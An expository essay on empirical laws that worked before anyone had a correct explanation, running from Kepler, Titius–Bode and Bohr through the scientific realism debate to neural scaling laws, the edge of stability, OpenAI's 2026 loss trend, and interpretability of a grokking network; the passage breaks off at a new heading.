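Niels Bohr supplied an explanation in 1913. In his atom the electron circles the nucleus like a planet, but only in orbits where its angular momentum is a whole number times *h*/2π (*h* is Planck's constant). It gives off light when it drops from one orbit to another. The formula follows, and so does the constant. With *m*ₑ and *q*ₑ for the electron's mass and charge and *c* for the speed of light, in the units Bohr used,

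*R* = 2π²*m*ₑ*q*ₑ⁴/(*h*³*c*).

From the values then available he got a figure about 6% below the measured one, a difference within the uncertainty of those values. He also allowed for the nucleus moving slightly, as Newton had corrected the third law for the Sun's motion. With that correction, the calculated constant for helium that has lost one electron is 4.0016 times hydrogen's, which matches the measured value.

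Physicists abandoned Bohr's orbits after about twelve years. In quantum mechanics the electron has no path, and its angular momentum in the lowest state is zero, whereas Bohr's model gave *h*/2π. The energies are the same as Bohr's, so Balmer's formula needed no change apart from small corrections that physicists already knew about.

### The nested solids

In his first book, *Mysterium cosmographicum* (1596), Kepler asked why there were exactly six planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer used Euclid's proof that there are only five regular solids. Kepler placed one solid in each gap between neighbouring planets' spheres, so that the outer sphere touched its corners and the inner sphere touched its faces. Five solids filled five gaps, so there were six planets.

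The solids also determine the sizes of the gaps between planets. The table compares these sizes with modern orbits, with each gap expressed as the inner planet's greatest distance from the Sun divided by the outer planet's least distance.

| Gap | Solid | Fraction from the solid | Actual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | cube | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Jupiter to Mars | tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.337 |
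| Mars to Earth | dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.736 |
| Earth to Venus | icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.741 |
| Venus to Mercury | octahedron | 0.577 | 0.650 |

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Kepler fitted the theory to the planets even though it has no adjustable numbers. He chose the order of the solids from 120 possible orders. Only 30 of these give different results, since the cube and the octahedron give the same fraction, as do the dodecahedron and the icosahedron. For Mercury, he also replaced the sphere inside the octahedron with a larger one that fits its square cross-section, which gives 0.707.

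Kepler knew that the solids matched the planets' distances imperfectly, and according to Tufts University he suspected Copernicus's distances. Tycho's better data didn't remove the mismatch. By 1619 Kepler held that God had departed slightly from the solids so that the planets' fastest and slowest speeds would form musical intervals. Saturn's are close to 4:5, a major third. Kepler published his third law in the same book as this theory. The discovery of Uranus later added a seventh planet, which would have required a sixth regular solid, but only five exist.

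### The Titius–Bode rule

Johann Titius published another rule for the planets' distances in 1766, and Johann Bode made it famous. In astronomical units,

*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^*k*,

with *k* = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, and so on outwards. Mercury needs an exception, in which the second term is simply left out.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
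| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |
| Pluto (found 1930) | 77.2 | 39.5 |

By 1801 the rule had made two successful predictions, but its success with Uranus was less striking than it seems. Up to Uranus, most bodies in the table are between 1.4 and 2.1 times as far from the Sun as the one before. If the next planet could have been anywhere in that range, the rule had about one chance in ten of coming within 2% by luck. Kepler's formula with the invented densities also got Uranus right and Neptune badly wrong.

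The rule even contributed to the discovery of Neptune. Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, points out that Adams and Le Verrier both used it as a first guide to the unknown planet's distance. Their final orbits had semi-major axes of 37.2 and 36.2 astronomical units; the true value is 30.1. Both men also made the planet two or three times too heavy and its orbit more than twelve times too eccentric.

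Le Verrier still got the direction right to within a degree, largely because his errors offset one another. His orbit was so eccentric that the planet, which he placed near perihelion in 1846, was only about 33 astronomical units from the Sun. The extra mass made up for the remaining error in distance. The vicarious hypothesis had similarly given correct directions from a wrong orbit, and Le Verrier's orbit would likewise have failed if used to find Neptune a few decades later.

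### The laws people remember

Fresnel's and Balmer's formulas are still standard in optics and atomic physics textbooks. Kepler's nested solids are remembered only as a curiosity, and Boulliau's construction is little known, though it fitted the observations of Mars as well as the area rule did. A list of famous laws therefore includes mostly those that survived, which makes survival look more common than it is.

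The bias can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 neat formulas with mistaken explanations all fitted their data, and 20 of them kept working. If textbooks mention 16 of the survivors and 4 of the failures, a reader who judges from the textbooks will put the survival rate at 80% when it is 20%.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, complained that philosophers who thought successful theories usually turn out to be true had read histories that leave out the theories unlike our own. Lyons adds that some awkward cases stay hidden because teachers can't present them as steps towards present-day science. He mentions W. J. M. Rankine, who derived several correct predictions in thermodynamics from a thoroughly false theory and tried but failed to derive them without it.

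A partial remedy is to count everything one person proposed. Kepler's three laws survived, but his egg-shaped orbit, nested solids, musical intervals, planetary densities and three-day rotation of the Sun did not. Most of these proposals failed, even though he was an unusually good astronomer.

### Lawlike and accidental regularities

The third law and the Titius–Bode rule both fitted the six known planets, so that fit can't explain the difference between them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard account of the problem in the 1950s. Only a lawlike regularity, not an accidental one, supports conclusions about cases that haven't come up. "All mammals have lungs" is lawlike, because if sharks were mammals they would have lungs. "Every coin in this pocket is silver" may be true, but it doesn't follow that a penny would have been silver if it had been in the pocket.

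It would be convenient if one could tell them apart by their form, or by how well they fit. Goodman showed that one can't, with an invented word. An object is "grue" if someone has examined it before now and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But they disagree about the next emerald. The same trick works on planets:

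(A) *T*² = *a*³ for every planet.

(B) *T*² = *a*³ for every planet discovered before 1700, and *T* = *a*² for every later one.

All of Kepler's evidence for A was equally evidence for B.

Mentioning a date isn't enough to rule B out, as the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain. If "bleen" means the reverse of "grue" (blue if examined before now, green if not), somebody who grew up with those two words would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that people have used "green" successfully in many past predictions and have never used "grue". That is true, but it seems to be a fact about people rather than emeralds, and it helps little with a new subject, where all the words are recent.

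A better reply is that "green" picks out a real similarity between things and "grue" does not. This is easy to accept for planets, since nobody thinks a planet's motion depends on when an astronomer first saw it, but that is already a belief about causes. To treat the third law as lawlike, Kepler needed some idea of what could and couldn't affect a planet's period, though he didn't need the right mechanism or even a detailed one. His false physics misled him about this, because it implied that a planet's density affects its period.

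Tufts University's notes suggest asking which cases the evidence supports the regularity for, instead of the yes-or-no question. In 1621, the evidence supported the third law well for the six known planets, less well for a seventh, and hardly at all for moons.

### Success without truth

Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is good reason to think it at least approximately true, including what it says about things nobody can observe. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this view, which is that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true.

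Laudan answered with a list of once-successful theories whose central objects don't exist. These objects include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether. He argued that a theory can't be close to the truth if its main terms refer to nothing. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose objects we still believe in, there were six whose objects we don't. He also cited unsuccessful theories whose central objects do exist. Eighteenth-century chemists had little success with theories based on atoms, and most of them gave atoms up.

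Laudan's six-to-one ratio was a guess, and he counted a theory as successful if it had generally worked well. Realists responded that a theory should count as successful only if it predicted something its inventor hadn't used in building it. This stricter standard removes the humours and probably most of the list. *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) questions Laudan's other premise, arguing that a theory might be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing.

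But the ether passes the stricter test. When light inside glass strikes the surface at a shallow enough angle, all of it reflects, and Fresnel's formulas give complex numbers. Fresnel took these to mean a shift in the timing of the wave. He calculated the angle at which two such reflections would turn ordinary polarised light into circularly polarised light, and made a glass block that did this. So a reduced form of Laudan's argument still holds. It also counts against mechanisms much more than against laws, since physicists still use the formulas Fresnel found using the ether theory.

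### Worrall: the equations survive

John Worrall built on this in 1989. He argued that successful theories get the mathematical structure right but not the nature of the things that have it, which would explain both their success and Laudan's list of successful theories that were later rejected. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had used the same example in 1900. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, he said that Fresnel's equations express true relations, and that "motion" and "electric current" are only names for whatever stands in those relations.

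Kepler's fibres fit this view well. If the Sun acts on them equally at every distance, the planet's distance changes at a rate *K* sin θ. Newton's theory gives (*he*/*l*) sin θ, which is the same equation with a new meaning for the constant. However, Kepler never wrote this equation down, and the magnetic force should have weakened with distance. We can identify the equation as the part worth keeping only because we know what came later.

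Fresnel's case is also unusual because his equations survived unchanged, while most old equations, including Kepler's, survive only as approximations. Ludwig Boltzmann made a related objection in 1901 to physicists who wanted to keep the equations but discard atoms. He argued that if history gives us reason to distrust hypotheses, it gives us reason to distrust equations too, and that physicists had used atoms to arrive at those equations.

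There is also a logical difficulty, known as Newman's problem. If the claim is only that *some* things stand in *some* relations with this structure, it is true of almost any collection with enough members, so we learn very little from it. According to Stathis Psillos, whom Stemeroff (2022) quotes, retained structure may also be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Physicists might keep equations because they are useful and familiar.

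Saatsi (2005) offers what seems a better reading of the Fresnel case, in which the formula worked because of properties that quite different things can have. These properties are more than bare structure. In the derivation above, Fresnel needed a quantity that is the same on both sides of the surface, and he needed energy to be conserved. Moving ether would meet both conditions, and electric and magnetic fields do meet them.

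### Psillos and Lyons: the parts that did the work

Psillos had a broader proposal in his 1999 book *Scientific Realism*. Divide a theory into its parts, and believe only the ones that it needed for its successful predictions. Laplace believed in caloric, for example, but his calculation of the speed of sound didn't depend on it. More exactly, a hypothesis *H* is essential to a prediction if

1. *H* and the theory's other assumptions together give the prediction;
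2. the other assumptions alone don't;
3. no other available hypothesis, consistent with the rest and not made up for the purpose, could replace *H*.

Lyons objects that the third condition is too vague to apply, because "available" could mean available to different people at different times. He adds that the condition has nothing to do with whether *H* helped produce the prediction. He would instead credit everything that actually led scientists to their successes, and he uses Kepler as an example.

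Kepler had used his false beliefs about the Sun's push to predict, correctly, that the Sun spins, in which direction, in roughly what plane, and that it does so faster than any planet goes round. Lyons argues that the same false beliefs, together with a sum of distances that Kepler knew to be wrong, led him to the area rule, and from there to the ellipse. Since Newton used Kepler's laws, the false beliefs deserve some credit even for Neptune. If false assumptions can't produce such successes except by a miracle, Lyons says, there have been a lot of miracles. (His list of successes wrongly includes the 1631 transit of Venus, which Gassendi missed.)

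This is an argument by counterexample, so it doesn't need the claim that most past theories were false. But it works only if we are very generous about which beliefs get credit for a law's success. The beliefs that led Kepler to try a curve are different from the reasons to think that Mars follows it. The ellipse would have fitted Tycho's observations just as well if Kepler had dreamed of it.

Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, gives the fullest reply on Psillos's behalf. He replaces the third condition with a simpler one, that *H* is essential only if no part of *H* would have been enough to make the prediction. Suppose Newton had said that a demigod lives in every body and attracts the others with a force *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². His predictions would have been correct, but they would not have supported the demigods, because the force alone is enough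 to derive them. Alai treats Mendeleev's periodic table in the same way. Mendeleev thought that atomic weight determines an element's chemistry, but he needed only some quantity that rises roughly with weight, as atomic number does.

Alai proposes that Kepler's theory had a true core, in which the solar system turns around the Sun as a coherent but flexible disc, held together by a force from the Sun that weakens with distance, and the planets' speeds are proportional to this force. The claim about speeds is false, since Saturn feels about 1/91 of the pull that the Earth does but moves at about a third of the Earth's speed. An earlier version, in Alai (2015), *Lyons, Kepler, and the commitments of deployment realism*, is safer, since its core is only that the planets move around a point near the Sun's centre because of something that weakens with distance.

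That is true, and it is enough to explain why Kepler's physics helped him. But it doesn't imply that the Sun spins, since in Newton's theory planets would also circle a motionless Sun. The longer version derives the spin only by treating the Sun as part of a turning disc, which more or less assumes the conclusion. The realist could more simply say that Kepler was somewhat lucky. A turning Sun had an even chance of turning in the direction he predicted, and his one precise figure, three days for the Sun's rotation, was wrong.

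Alai also concedes that scientists can never be certain a hypothesis is essential, either at the time or later, because someone may always find that a weaker part of it would do. Physicists called Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the fine details of the hydrogen spectrum a miracle, because he derived it from orbits that don't exist. According to Alai, the philosopher Peter Vickers showed only in 2018 which of Sommerfeld's premises had been enough to derive the formula. Psillos's advice is therefore sound, but hard to follow before a better theory arrives. The dispute continues, and Lyons returned to it at book length in *Scientific Realism* (2025).

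### What separated the survivors from the failures

Three features seem to have made a difference, and all of them are visible without a correct mechanism.

| Law | What its author chose to fit the data | New kinds of case | Independent support for its numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's third law | the exponent 3/2 | moons | nearly fixed perihelia, which also require an inverse-square pull |
| Fresnel's equations | nothing | total reflection | refractive index, measured from bending |
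| Balmer's formula | *B*, and the form of the fraction | other series of lines | *R*, calculated from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant |
| Titius–Bode rule | 0.4, 0.3, the doubling, an exception for Mercury | none | none |
| Nested solids | one order out of 30, a change for Mercury | none | none |

Having few fitted numbers counts in a law's favour, but such a law can still fail. Boulliau's construction had no more fitted numbers than the area rule, and Hall's altered law of gravity had only one, yet both failed. Successful new predictions are stronger evidence when they concern a new kind of case. Uranus and Ceres fit the Titius–Bode rule, but they orbit the Sun, like the planets the rule was based on. A similar rule for Jupiter's moons needs new numbers, whereas Kepler's third law keeps its exponent and changes only the mass at the centre.

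Agreement between independent measurements is probably the best sign of the three, because unrelated methods rarely give the same number by chance. Such agreement settled the long argument over atoms. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin listed about a dozen ways of finding the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas, from evidence such as the jiggling of tiny grains, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The answers all lay between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³.

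These signs can be slow to appear. In 1621 the third law fitted Jupiter's moons only roughly and had no independent support, so a cautious astronomer might reasonably have classed it with the solids. The five laws are also a small and biased sample, because they were chosen for being well remembered.

Even a law with all three features can have a false mechanism. Bohr's model of the atom had no adjustable numbers, gave the right constant for hydrogen, and predicted the ratio for helium to four decimal places. Physicists had excellent reason to trust his energy levels, but he was wrong that the electron moved in a circle.

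## Empirical laws of network training without an agreed explanation, 2017–2026

Scaling laws, the closest thing deep learning has to Kepler's third law, are formulas that relate a network's prediction error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers found these formulas by fitting curves to measurements, and AI companies use them to plan expensive training runs. Simon and colleagues, who also draw the comparison with Kepler, write that they still don't know why the error falls as it does or what sets the rate.

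In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks to translate, recognise speech, classify images and predict text, using increasingly large datasets. In each case the error followed a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in data cut the error by about the same factor. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't seem to change its steepness.

For language models, the usual formula is

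*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the loss, which is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and *B* set how much limited size and limited data add to the loss, and α and β set how quickly those additions shrink as *N* and *D* grow. All five constants come from fitting.

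### How to divide the computing power

Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised using most of any increase in computing power to make models larger. For ten times the computing power, the team recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers in this period built very large models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

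In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann overturned this advice. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate. One of their three methods was to fit the formula above, which gave

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

For Gopher, this comes to

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993.

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss therefore came from too little data. The team trained a model called Chinchilla with a quarter as many weights (70 billion) on 1.4 trillion tokens, at about the same cost. The formula gives it

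1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937,

and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The constants were wrong, however. At a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β,

and for Chinchilla's budget the printed constants put the best model at about 32 billion weights, less than half Chinchilla's size. The team's other two methods disagreed with this. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the published graphs and fitted the formula again.

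| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482 and 0.348 |
| *B* and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Loss for Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best size for Chinchilla's budget | 32 billion weights | 73 billion weights |

The two versions make nearly the same predictions for existing models but differ on which model to build next and how low the loss can go. The corrected constants support the advice DeepMind had actually followed.

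Hoffmann's team explained why the 2020 advice had been so different by pointing to how the learning rate, the step size η in training, had been set. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 team had used the same schedule for short and long runs, which makes the short ones look worse than they would with a schedule matched to their length.

This guess was reasonable but seems to have been mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result, then changed one thing at a time and traced the disagreement to three causes. The 2020 team had left out the network's last layer when counting computation, had spent too long raising the learning rate at the start of training for small models, and had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. After fixing these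 problems, Porian and colleagues got DeepMind's answer without carefully lowering the learning rate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also attribute much of the discrepancy to how weights were counted. The 2020 team had left out the weights that store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 128 numbers for each, that is 6.4 million weights, while four ordinary layers of the same width hold 0.8 million. In GPT-3, these weights make up well under 1% of the model. Leaving them out makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size appears to grow faster with computing power than it does.

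DeepMind's advice was right, even though its published constants were inaccurate and its explanation of the earlier mistake was mostly wrong. Developers could rely on the advice because DeepMind had tested it directly by training Chinchilla.

### Three explanations of the power law

One explanation starts from the dimension of the data. A photograph may have a million pixels, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Call that number *d*, and picture the data as lying on a *d*-dimensional surface. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network with *N* weights in effect cuts this surface into about *N* patches and fits something simple, such as a flat piece, to each. The patches then have a width of about *N*^(−1/*d*). A flat piece misses a smooth curve by roughly the width squared, and the loss grows as the square of the miss, so

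avoidable loss ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*), or α = 4/*d*.

The relation held in artificial tasks where Sharma and Kaplan could control *d*. For language, α = 0.34 would require about 12 dimensions, while the α = 0.076 from the 2020 fit, which omitted *E*, would require about 53. Researchers have to settle which exponent is right before they can say whether the theory predicts it.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that networks learn separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1+α)). A network with room for *n* skills learns the first *n*, and adding up the frequencies of the rest gives an avoidable loss proportional to *n*^(−α). If *n* is proportional to *N*, this is the size term in the formula.

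The same model predicts the data term. If a network must see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, then *D* tokens are enough for about *D*^(1/(1+α)) skills, which gives

β = α/(1 + α).

β should therefore always be smaller than α. With the 2022 constants, the prediction is 0.25 and the fitted value 0.28, which looks encouraging. With the corrected constants the prediction is 0.26 and the fitted value 0.37. The simplest version of the theory thus agrees better with the fit that turned out to be wrong. (It also predicts that individual skills appear abruptly while the average improves smoothly. Michaud and colleagues saw this in a toy task built from many small puzzles.)

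Yizhou Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the loss comes from features sharing the same space. A layer with *m* activations has room for only *m* perpendicular directions. If the network has to represent far more than *m* features, their directions overlap and interfere. For random directions the squared overlap averages 1/*m*, so the avoidable loss should fall as 1/*m*, largely regardless of how common each feature is.

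The number of weights grows roughly as the width squared times the number of layers. If developers increase both together, *N* ∝ *m*³ and

α = 1/3,

which is very close to the fitted 0.34 or 0.35. This is the only one of the three explanations to give a number for α without first measuring something about the data. But it depends on how developers enlarge their models, and it leaves β unexplained.

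All three explanations yield a power law, so the power law's good fit doesn't show which is correct. All three could also be partly correct. Simon and colleagues conclude that no existing framework reliably predicts the exponents in advance across realistic settings. They add that the exponents may depend on the architecture and training method as well as the data, which would be a problem for any theory based on the data alone.

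The first two theories also contain a number that is hard to measure independently. Anyone who works out *d* from α, and then uses *d* to explain α, is doing what Kepler did with the densities of the planets. Measuring the number first avoids this. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues tried this in 2026 for the data exponent, using two statistics of the text itself: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions matched small models trained on two text collections, and Simon and colleagues count the work as recent progress.

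### The edge of stability

One law of training got a good explanation within a couple of years. It concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.)

Sharpness matters because training moves in steps. Suppose that near the bottom of a valley the loss is ½*Sx*², where *x* is the distance from the bottom and *S* the sharpness. The slope is *Sx*, so a step with learning rate η gives

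*x*(new) = (1 − η*S*) *x*(old).

*x* shrinks as long as the sharpness *S* is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step jumps across the valley and lands farther up the other side. With η = 0.02, the limit is 100. At a sharpness of 99, *x* shrinks by 2% a step, and at 101 it grows by 2% a step, which makes it seven times larger after a hundred steps.

Textbooks therefore recommended keeping the learning rate low enough to stay under the limit. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks don't stay under it. They trained three architectures to classify small images, using every training example at every step. In each case the sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value, a regime they called the edge of stability. The loss became bumpy but kept falling over the longer run. Halving the learning rate doubled the level at which the sharpness settled.

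The simple calculation explains the number 2/η but wrongly predicts that training should blow up there. Alex Damian and colleagues found the missing part in 2022. In a real network the sharpness changes from place to place, so let it depend on a second coordinate, *y*. The loss is then ½*S*(*y*)*x*², and its slope in the *y* direction is ½*S*′(*y*)*x*². One training step moves *y* by −½η*S*′(*y*)*x*², which changes the sharpness by approximately

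−½ η *S*′(*y*)² *x*².

Bouncing across a valley in the loss pushes the network towards places where the valley is wider, which lowers the sharpness. Bigger bounces push harder. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the bounces die down and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The mechanism also makes predictions beyond the original regularity, such as the typical size of the bounces, *x*. If the rest of training raises the sharpness by ρ per step, the two effects balance when *x*² = 2ρ/(η*S*′²). In 2025 Cohen and colleagues went further by separating training into a smooth average path and oscillations. According to Simon and colleagues, this line of work's predictions closely match experiments.

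Researchers can also use a stability calculation to work out how the law changes under other conditions, much as they can use Newton's theory to correct Kepler's third law for a heavy planet. Many developers use momentum, in which each step carries over a fraction of the previous one. If that fraction is 0.9, the limit becomes 3.8/η, and the sharpness settles there instead. When each step uses only a small sample of the examples, as in most practical training, the sharpness tends to stay lower.

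Theorists can explain why sharpness stops rising. They have also proved that it rises in networks without the nonlinear operation between layers, but they have no quantitative explanation for the rise in realistic networks. None of this work explains what any particular trained network has learned.

Another regularity turned out to follow from a symmetry. Take a network with just two weights, *u* and *v*, that multiplies its input by *uv*. If *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to *uv*, then with very small steps *u* changes at the rate −*vg* and *v* at the rate −*ug*, so

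d(*u*² − *v*²)/d*t* = −2*uvg* + 2*uvg* = 0.

Researchers first noticed the matrix version of this in linear networks, where it looked like a curiosity. They later showed that it holds because doubling *u* and halving *v* leaves the output unchanged, and that other symmetries give similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks.

Simon and colleagues warn that most statistics of a network follow no simple, general law, or at least don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Their examples are the successful cases, as are the laws in physics textbooks.

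### The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed that developers use this loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

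Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out a sharp bend in the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out one unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster.

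The change is also large in absolute terms. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. Converted from logarithms, these losses mean that the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%.

The larger yearly drops in loss don't necessarily mean that a scaling law broke, since time isn't a variable in the law. If a developer keeps to one training recipe and multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, the avoidable part of the loss should shrink by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drops should get smaller. They got much bigger, so something besides the date must have changed, possibly the growth of computing power, the training method, the mix of training text, or the law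 itself.

The published graph can't distinguish these possibilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for a graph with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once, with plenty of computing power available. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

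A rough calculation suggests that it could be enough. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from models of 2012–2023 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months (with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months). Two years at that rate is worth an eightfold increase in computing power. With size and data in the best proportion, the avoidable loss falls as

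*C*^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about *C*^(−0.18) with the 2024 constants,

where *C* is the computing power. How much *C* must grow to bring the loss from 0.91 down to 0.76 depends on *E*, which outsiders don't know for OpenAI's code. If *E* is 0.4, it takes a factor of 7, and the saved-up research would cover it. If *E* is 0.6, it takes a factor of 41, and OpenAI would also have needed about five times as much actual computing power. (The exponent comes from ordinary text and may be different for code.)

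So the bend probably reflects better training methods, which change *A* and *B*, rather than a failure of the law. Kepler's third law likewise needs a new constant for Jupiter's moons. But astronomers can use Newton's theory to calculate that constant from Jupiter's mass, whereas a developer with a new training method has to train a series of models and fit *A* and *B* again.

If this defence treats every surprise as a change in *A* and *B*, no observation could count against the law. A fair test would hold the method fixed, fit the formula to small models, and check whether large ones fall on the curve. OpenAI's graph is not such a test, because the methods changed from model to model.

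The figure of seven also depends heavily on how flat the line was before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored barely better on this measure than GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. It also notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the later speed-up. That can't by itself explain a bend in 2026, two years after GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

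Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The loss can bend without a similar bend in what the models can do. According to Techkoll, two indexes combining many tests of ability show no break at the corresponding time. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, which can raise test scores while the pretraining loss barely moves.

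Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, made a related point the day before in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Judged by pretraining loss alone, OpenAI would have seemed to make almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models learned to reason in those years.

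## Networks whose inner workings were explained more than once, 2022–2026

Scaling laws describe how average error changes from one network to the next, but not how any particular network gets its answers. To explain that, researchers often start with a network so small that they can check its output for every possible input. They have still disagreed about how such networks work, even with their behavior fully known.

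### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer mixes information from different tokens, in proportions that depend on the tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes the result through a row of neurons, which here replace negative totals with zero. This network had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons.

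The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly learned to add the other pairs too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°, stored as cosines and sines:

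cos 240° = −0.5, sin 240° = −0.866; cos 180° = −1, sin 180° = 0.

The network then combines the two angles *A* and *B* with the school formulas for a sum:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0.5,

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 0.866.

These correspond to 60°, the angle for 2. Finally, each possible answer, with angle *C*, gets the score cos(*A* + *B* − *C*). The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock.

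On a single circle, neighbouring numbers modulo 113 are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and each of its neighbours 0.998. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle *k*, one step is *k* times as large. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and each of its neighbours −2.0.

A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (one for every pair of inputs and every possible answer). Replacing the network's scores with this sum reduced the error. Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by removing parts of the scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else cut it by 70%. They tracked the same frequencies through training and found that the algorithm was forming long before the sudden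 jump in accuracy.

### The clock and the pizza

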